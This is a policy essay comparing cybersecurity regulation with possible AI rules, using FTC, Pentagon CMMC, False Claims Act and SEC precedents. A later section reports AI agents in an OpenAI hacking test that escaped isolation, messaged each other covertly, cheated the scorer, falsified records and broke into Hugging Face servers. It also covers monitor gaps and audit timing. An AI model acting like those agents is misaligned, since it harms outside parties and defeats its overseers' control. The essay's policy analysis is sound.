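Cybersecurity is the closest American precedent for regulating AI through existing law. No general federal statute requires private companies to secure their computers. Hospitals and banks have their own security rules, but most other companies' federal security duties grew out of consumer protection law, government contracts and securities law. The oldest of these duties go back more than 20 years, long enough to judge whether they changed what companies did or mainly produced paperwork.

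### Wyndham and LabMD

The FTC began bringing data-security cases in 2002 under section 5, the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. At first it pursued companies that had broken a promise to protect customers' data, and from 2005 it also treated poor security as unfair in itself. Almost every company settled, so for years no appeals court decided whether the FTC had this power.

The hotel company Wyndham refused to settle. Hackers had broken into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stolen the payment card details of more than 600,000 customers. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that careless security could be "unfair" and that the FTC didn't have to publish detailed rules before suing. Wyndham then accepted a 20-year order with yearly outside audits of how it protected card data, but paid no fine.

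LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, did better in court. In 2005 a billing manager installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed the records of about 9,300 patients. The FTC brought its case in August 2013, according to Mondaq's *11th Circuit Sides With LabMD in Challenge to FTC Data Security Enforcement*, and eventually ordered LabMD to adopt a reasonable security programme. In June 2018 another appeals court assumed that the laboratory's security had been unfair but struck the order down as too vague to enforce. Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order* (2018) quotes the court's criticism that the order "says precious little about how this is to be accomplished". LabMD had already closed by then, and Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Overturns FTC LabMD Order* notes that most accounts attribute the closure to the cost of fighting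 the FTC.

The FTC can sue over poor security without detailed rules, but its orders must be specific. It adapted quickly, and its 2019 orders named particular measures, such as encryption and regular testing, and required a senior manager to certify compliance every year. An order telling a frontier developer to run a "reasonable safety programme" would be too vague, like the order in LabMD, and the FTC would find it harder to name specific measures than it did for cybersecurity.

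The evidence that these cases changed conduct is mixed and fairly thin. In a 2011 article, law professors Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reported interviews with corporate privacy officers, who said the FTC's cases had helped make privacy a priority in their companies. But they interviewed only nine officers, all of whom their peers regarded as leaders. The FTC had brought only about 60 data-security cases by 2017, roughly four a year, so a careless company was unlikely ever to face one.

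Outside assessments under FTC orders can also miss a lot. Facebook had been under a privacy order since 2012, and in 2017 its assessor, the accounting firm PwC, told the FTC that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. During the period PwC examined, Facebook had discovered that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. The FTC later fined Facebook $5 billion for violating the order.

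### Defence contractors that assessed themselves

Defence contractors often hold "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not classified, such as technical drawings of weapons parts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO)'s *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that since 2016 the Pentagon has required contractors with such information to meet 110 security requirements from a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard, including two-factor authentication and staff training. Contractors had until the end of 2017 to comply, and for years the Pentagon mostly accepted their own statements that they had done so.

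Many contractors had not complied. GAO cites a 2019 report in which the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors were not applying the requirements consistently. In 2022 the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Ten contractors are too few to estimate a failure rate for the industry, but the inspector general's reviews are the best evidence available because the investigators examined the companies' systems and had no commercial interest in the results. *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, from PubKGroup, reports a GAO finding that the Pentagon's own systems met only 78% of the requirements.

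The Pentagon responded by creating the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme to check that contractors meet the existing requirements. Companies with the least sensitive information would still assess themselves. Most companies with defence-related controlled information would need a certificate from a private assessor every three years, and government assessors would examine suppliers to the most sensitive programmes. A private assessor would read a company's policies, interview its staff and test some of its security measures.

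| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Contracts require the 110 measures; contractors assess themselves |
| 2019 | Inspector general finds inconsistent compliance |
| 2020 | Pentagon establishes CMMC |
| November 2021 | Pentagon announces a simpler version and suspends its pilot |
| October 2024 | Revised programme becomes a federal regulation |
| November 2025 | Phase I: new contracts start to require CMMC self-assessments |
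| July 2026 | Pentagon suspends Phase II, four months before outside certification was due to become widespread |

In July the Pentagon also told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from current solicitations and existing contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Ten years after the contract duty began, the government still has no routine outside check that contractors are meeting it. The 110 requirements remain in force, and the government still makes some spot checks.

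The Pentagon blamed the cost to small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of its suppliers. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, spoke of "prohibitive compliance costs" in Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. By the Pentagon's estimate, an initial outside assessment costs a small company about $102,000, of which only $31,000 goes to the assessor. The Small Business Administration puts the total cost of compliance at up to $594,000. But as CSIS notes, much of that larger sum is for security that contractors were already supposed to have. A company that can't afford certification because it still has to buy that security has probably been breaking its contract for years.

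The shortage of assessors was a better reason for delay. In December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, about 80,000 contractors need certification at this level. Over a three-year cycle, each firm would have to assess about 290 contractors a year, more than one every working day. GAO found that the Pentagon had no documented plan in case the private sector couldn't supply enough assessors. Officials expected to rely on waivers, which GAO warned could defeat the purpose of the programme.

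Contractors and officials still disagree about what to do next. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, opposed loosening the standard. DefenseScoop reported that the department's request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses. By late October, the department's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). They included clearer labelling of sensitive information and possibly a narrower restart of outside certification, but the security company Hive Systems stresses in *CMMC Pause* that these were only options.

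It is hard to tell how much safer any of this made defence information. In its request for comments, which the SBA Office of Advocacy reproduced, the department asked contractors whether their self-assessments had improved security or were "performed only for compliance purposes", which suggests it had not measured the effect itself. The prospect of certification got some companies to act. In a survey by Redspin, most respondents had a certificate or were still working towards one after the suspension, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. But Redspin sells certification services, and the companies that answered are probably keener on certification than most.

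### Suing contractors for fraud

A contractor that lies about its security can also be sued under the False Claims Act, a Civil War law. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim to the government must pay up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Whistleblowers can start a case and keep part of any money recovered. In October 2021 the Justice Department announced it would use the Act against companies that misrepresented their cybersecurity.

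By September 2025 it had reached at least 15 settlements, worth about $80 million in total. Nine of them, worth about $52 million, came in the previous 12 months. The defence contractor MORSECORP paid $4.6 million. In 2021 it had reported a security score of 104, on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant it later hired put the score at −142. MORSECORP waited almost a year to correct the figure, and by then it had received a subpoena. In another case, a research arm of Georgia Tech paid $875,000. Neither case required a breach, because, as Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* explains, the company is liable for the false certification itself.

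That makes fraud law useful against a risk that has not yet led to harm. But someone has to discover the lie, and that person often works for the company. The former head of cybersecurity at the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne sued it in 2015, and the company settled for $9 million in 2022.

For most contractors the threat of a settlement is small. The $52 million recovered in the busiest year comes to $650 for each of the 80,000 contractors that need certification, and even that is too high because some of the companies that paid weren't defence suppliers. A contractor that considered only its average risk would not spend $594,000 on security to avoid $650 a year in settlements. Companies may respond to a frightening headline more strongly than this sum suggests, but we can't tell from the settlements how many did. So although the settlements are good evidence that some contractors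 made false statements, they are weak evidence that the rest became more secure.

The suspension of CMMC may make these lawsuits more important. Ramish and Prince (2026), in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, argue that contractors' own statements will face closer scrutiny now that fewer outsiders will check them. The government would then be using fraud suits, which usually take years, in place of routine inspections.

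### Reporting attacks to investors

The SEC adopted its rule on cyber incidents in July 2023, and most listed companies had to follow it from that December. A company must report an attack within four business days of deciding that the attack is material. Because the four days start with that decision rather than with the attack's discovery, a slow internal investigation can delay the report, though the SEC forbids unreasonable delay. The company must also describe in its annual report how it manages cyber risk.

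The rule produced more disclosure, but much of it was uninformative. The law firm Paul Hastings examined 75 disclosures by 48 companies from roughly the rule's first year and found that fewer than 10% described a material effect on the business. Many companies filed before they knew whether the attack was material, perhaps for fear of being accused of hiding it. In May 2024 an SEC official asked them to report such attacks under a different, optional heading. That made the mandatory reports easier to interpret, but the filings still can't show whether companies became harder to hack. In May 2025 five banking associations asked the SEC to repeal the four-day requirement, arguing that early publicity can help attackers. A ransomware gang had already tried to use the rule in November 2023, when it complained to the SEC that one of its victims had failed to report the attack.

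The SEC had less success when it tried to regulate security itself. In 2023 it sued SolarWinds, a software company whose compromised updates had let Russian spies into federal agencies. The agency argued that the company's poor security violated a 1977 law on "internal accounting controls". A federal judge rejected that argument in 2024, holding that the law concerns financial accounting. He let the SEC pursue a claim that SolarWinds had misled investors about its security, but the agency dropped the whole case in November 2025. An agency that tried to use an accounting law to regulate the safety testing of AI models would probably lose for the same reason.

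The best measurement of a disclosure duty's effect comes from laws written specifically to require disclosure. In 2003, states began requiring companies to tell people when hackers had taken their data. A 2011 study by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared states before and after they passed such laws and estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average. The effect is modest, but the study measured harm to the public, which none of the evidence on the federal duties does.

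### How well the comparison fits AI

Cybersecurity and AI both change faster than their rules do. CMMC still uses the 2020 version of NIST's standard, although NIST replaced it in May 2024. The bodies that certify and train assessors told GAO they could need up to a year to update their courses and exams once the Pentagon settled its new rules. AI developers can release several generations of models in that time.

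In both fields, it is also unclear which supplier is responsible for what. Main contractors have demanded the stricter level of CMMC from small subcontractors that don't handle controlled information, in case they do later. This is one reason the programme became so unpopular. Contractors could be similarly cautious under the GSA's AI clause, which also covers some subcontractors.

However, the approach was easier to apply in cybersecurity because NIST had already published the 110 requirements, so the Pentagon's contracts could simply refer to them. No comparable list exists of measures known to make a frontier model safe. Breaches were also common enough for companies to learn which precautions worked, whereas AI catastrophes are too rare for that. A duty to report smaller failures, such as OpenAI's losses of control during testing, would supply some of the missing data.

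Checking compliance should be easier in AI because there are far fewer companies. The Pentagon needed to check tens of thousands of suppliers, many of them tiny, whereas America has perhaps ten frontier developers. Even a small group of qualified assessors could examine all of them every year, and a fee of $102,000 would be negligible for a company that spends billions. Much of the ten-year delay came from problems of scale that frontier regulation wouldn't have, so it is a poor guide to how long AI regulation would take. But the Pentagon also lost about four years, from 2016 to 2020, before it set up a programme to check what contractors were telling it. Congress could avoid that part of the delay by deciding who will do the checking in the same law that creates the duty.

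Someone also has to check the assessors. A 2025 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had not properly ensured that private assessment firms met all its conditions before authorising them, according to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026). The programme had a published standard, an accreditation body and years to prepare, whereas the companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire their AI auditors without any of these.

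## Which approach reaches which case?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The model behind most of the attack was unreleased and no customer had bought it, so the attack is a hard case for rules that depend on a sale. Three hypothetical cases test the approaches in other ways.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first signs came two months earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that in May and June, agents in training runs found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, although the company had tried to isolate them. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff repaired it and closed some of the gaps, but those leading the response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.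 OpenAI then restarted its security tests.

The tests measured how well models could exploit flaws in software. In its first statement on the attack, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had reduced its models' usual refusals to help with hacking in order to see the most they could do. There were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, so some may have been impossible. On 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks set up a new message board and began looking for ways to cheat.

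METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. The agents began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. They gained nothing from the attack, because they had already found a way to cheat that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted.

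The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's summary of the company's statement, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. The agents used four accounts on four other online services and broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. They were also breaking further into OpenAI's research systems until 19 July.

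On 16 July, the public learned of the attack from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but didn't yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI says that its monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, that its staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and that it told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. California's lawsuit alleges instead that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI published its full account, including the signs from May, on 26 August.

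METR took no payment for its investigation, but OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The public therefore knows about the company's conduct mostly from OpenAI and from the state that is suing it.

### Why OpenAI didn't have to report it

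California's SB 53, which was in force at the time, requires developers to report critical safety incidents. But on 10 August a state emergency official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They thought the last condition was the hardest to meet because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

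Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR later found that about 7% of the agent records it evaluated contained falsified entries, all of them small, which slightly supports the argument that there was deception. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool the scoring program.

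KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law as excluding this kind of test altogether. Arnold and Llerena disagree because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. They are more persuasive in their broader complaint that it makes little sense to require a report only after somebody has established that an incident showed deception or increased risk, since officials need the report to find that out.

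### Three hypothetical cases and the results

Suppose a foreign laboratory publishes an open-weight model, and criminals use it to break into computer networks. In a second case, a customer uses a commercial chatbot to write messages that trick people into sending money. In a third, a private American developer with no federal contracts trains a dangerous model and keeps it for its own research.

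The table treats the main federal bills as if they had passed, because the column for approval and audit would otherwise be almost empty. "Before" means the approach could act before the harm, and "after" means it could act only afterwards. An asterisk marks an entry that is open to dispute.

| Case | Approval and audit | Liability | Purchasing | Tax | Access | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
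| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Before* | After | No | No | No | After* |
| Foreign open-weight model helps attackers | No | After* | No | No | Before* | No |
| Customer commits fraud with a commercial model | No* | After* | No | No | No | Before* |
| Private developer keeps a dangerous model | Before* | After | No | No | Before* | No |

Purchasing rules fail in all four cases because the government isn't the customer. A contract clause can keep a foreign model out of federal systems, but it can't stop a criminal from downloading the model. Taxes fail because a developer can pay the tax and carry on, and a foreign laboratory may owe none. Courts can impose liability only after someone has suffered harm.

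Access rules could not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was entitled to the computing it was using. They don't stop the fraud either, since checking a customer's age or nationality doesn't reveal whether the customer plans to cheat people. Securities law doesn't cover a foreign laboratory that sells no shares in the United States, and it doesn't require a private developer to publish anything about its research.

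### The disputed entries

Direct regulation might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal deployment, but these agents escaped during a test. A law that requires more testing of dangerous abilities would create more chances for such escapes unless it also set standards for how developers contain and monitor the models.

Monitoring was the clearest failure. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though this may be optimistic because OpenAI made the estimate after studying the attack. Still, an auditor could have found this gap in monitoring at any time by asking for a list of unmonitored activities.

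An auditor could have found the agents' unauthorised messages before the attack on Hugging Face only by visiting in the preceding 60 days, because the first message dates from 12 May. A single yearly visit on a random date would have had about a one in six chance of falling in that period, and visits every six months about a one in three chance. Evaluators working permanently inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would have been there throughout.

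Financial law might require a listed developer to disclose an attack like this one, but only if it was material to the developer's own investors.

With the foreign model, victims might be able to sue an American company that built a product on it. But an attacker who runs the model on a private computer is the deployer, and probably couldn't pay for the damage even if identified. Chip controls are marked "before" because a laboratory with fewer advanced chips may train a weaker model or take longer. But the controls don't reliably prevent a useful model. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, came out nearly four years after the main controls began, and Hugging Face found it good enough to analyse the July attack.

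Hugging Face had tried American models first, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. With GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, the company analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours rather than days. This counts against banning such models, which the administration was reportedly considering in July. Lau and colleagues recount that more than 20 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, urged the administration to preserve access to open models. A ban would stop law-abiding companies like Hugging Face from using Chinese models, but criminals could keep using copies they already had.

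Approval and audit get a "no" for the fraud case because the main bills are about catastrophes, and most frauds do far less damage. The entry is disputed because a developer that watches its accounts for would-be terrorists may also catch some fraudsters.

A person who uses a chatbot to write fraudulent messages is liable for the fraud, but the developer's liability is much less clear, since people wrote convincing scams long before chatbots. Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, would treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous and therefore subject to strict liability. He thinks this approach suits a world in which models both hack infrastructure and scam ordinary people. Even under strict liability, a victim would have to prove that the model made a difference.

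Banks may do more to prevent this fraud than any AI rule. Federal law already requires them to watch for suspicious transactions, and a bank that spots one may be able to hold the payment before the money is gone, whether a person or a model wrote the message.

Whether and how the private developer would be covered depends on which bill passes. The SAFE AI Act would cover its model before internal deployment, but MONITOR would not cover a model that the developer never released. If the developer had no sales, the FRONTIER Act would reach it mainly through incident reports and emergency orders.

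Export law is a more surprising possibility. Bullock (2026) reports in *Congress Should Do Something* that in June the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. A similar order could keep foreign employees away from an internal model, but the developer could continue with American staff, and Commerce would first have to know that the model existed.

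### Combining the tools

A reporting duty would make liability more useful. For five days Hugging Face couldn't say publicly who had attacked it, and a victim can't sue an unknown developer. Reports of earlier escapes would also help a plaintiff show that the next one was foreseeable. But they would not settle whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, applies when nobody told the agent to hack. Law firms have asked this, and *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) raises the question for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that the law requires intent, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Negligence is therefore the more promising claim.

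Audits would also help in gathering evidence. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If so, even a state attorney general may struggle to find out what happened inside a developer. An auditor with a legal right to the records would not depend on the company's goodwill, or on terms like those METR accepted.

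Access rules and direct regulation work well together in the case of the private developer. Cloud companies could report large training runs by American customers, and chip sellers could report large orders, so the regulator would know which developers to examine. The regulator could then test the model, which cloud companies and chip sellers have no authority to do.

If Congress used every indirect tool but did not regulate developers directly, officials might learn how much computing the private developer uses, but they could not require it to test the model or stop using it. Indirect tools also do little to prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

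Direct regulation also has gaps, the largest of which is foreign open-weight models. Once the weights are public, the most useful thing the government can do is help potential victims defend themselves. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a Treasury-led clearinghouse that helps agencies and companies fix software flaws that AI has discovered. Developers could also approve trustworthy defenders in advance, so that safeguards don't block them in an emergency. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme, but only after the attack.

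A direct law also can't make a company report something it hasn't understood. Suppose the law had required OpenAI to report unauthorised internet access by its agents within 15 days. If the 15 days had started on 26 May, the date OpenAI gives for the first such access, the report would have been due by 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. But the team that noticed the access would have had to recognise it as reportable and tell the people responsible for reporting. OpenAI says it has since written clearer rules on when staff must raise concerns and who can stop a run.

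### Do weaker duties lead to stronger ones?

Indirect duties might prepare auditors and officials for a direct law, or they might make such a law seem unnecessary. Some evidence supports each view, but much of it comes from weak direct laws, because indirect duties on AI are so new.

Bullock argues for starting early because he thinks that AI may require serious federal regulation within the next ten years, possibly within two, and that the government can't build the necessary expertise in a few months. A modest programme would give officials practice and leave a legal structure that a later administration could strengthen. Later bills can also reuse the wording of early laws, as the June draft of the Great American AI Act did when it copied some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53.

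The expertise can disappear quickly, though. Chris Fall left as director of CAISI in July after three months. Weak audit rules may also produce bad auditors. Illinois will require audits, but its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed standards, and Bullock expects auditors there to compete by being lenient. If they do, they would be a poor foundation for a federal system.

Financial regulation offers a somewhat encouraging example of a weak direct law growing stronger. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, describes how Congress in 1934 left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. The SEC's chairman William O. Douglas said that government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". In 1975, after experience exposed gaps in this system, Congress gave the SEC much more power over the exchanges' rules and discipline. But that took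 41 years, and because the exchanges had been under a law written for them from the start, the example doesn't show that an indirect duty turns into a direct one.

California has moved faster. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed and which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen that law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The attack was surely the main reason OpenAI changed its position, but SB 53 gave the company a specific law to propose amending.

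SB 53 has also helped officials deflect criticism. When Mission Local asked about the veto of SB 1047 after the attack, Newsom's office pointed out that he had since signed SB 53, which had not required a report. A former OpenAI employee told the site that SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by about two years. That estimate is a guess, and SB 53 can't have caused the veto, which came a year earlier. Without SB 53, the narrower bill, California might have had no frontier AI law.

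Federal export controls are better evidence about indirect regulation, and they have both strengthened the case for a new law and reduced the president's incentive to seek one. Bullock thinks the Fable 5 order showed that Congress urgently needed to write a proper law, because officials had improvised with powers meant for something else and given Anthropic no due process. But Lawfare cites an argument by Alan Rozenshtein, one of its editors, that these controls are already a de facto kill switch for frontier models. A president with such a switch has less reason to ask Congress for new powers, and Trump already thinks the government doesn't need any.
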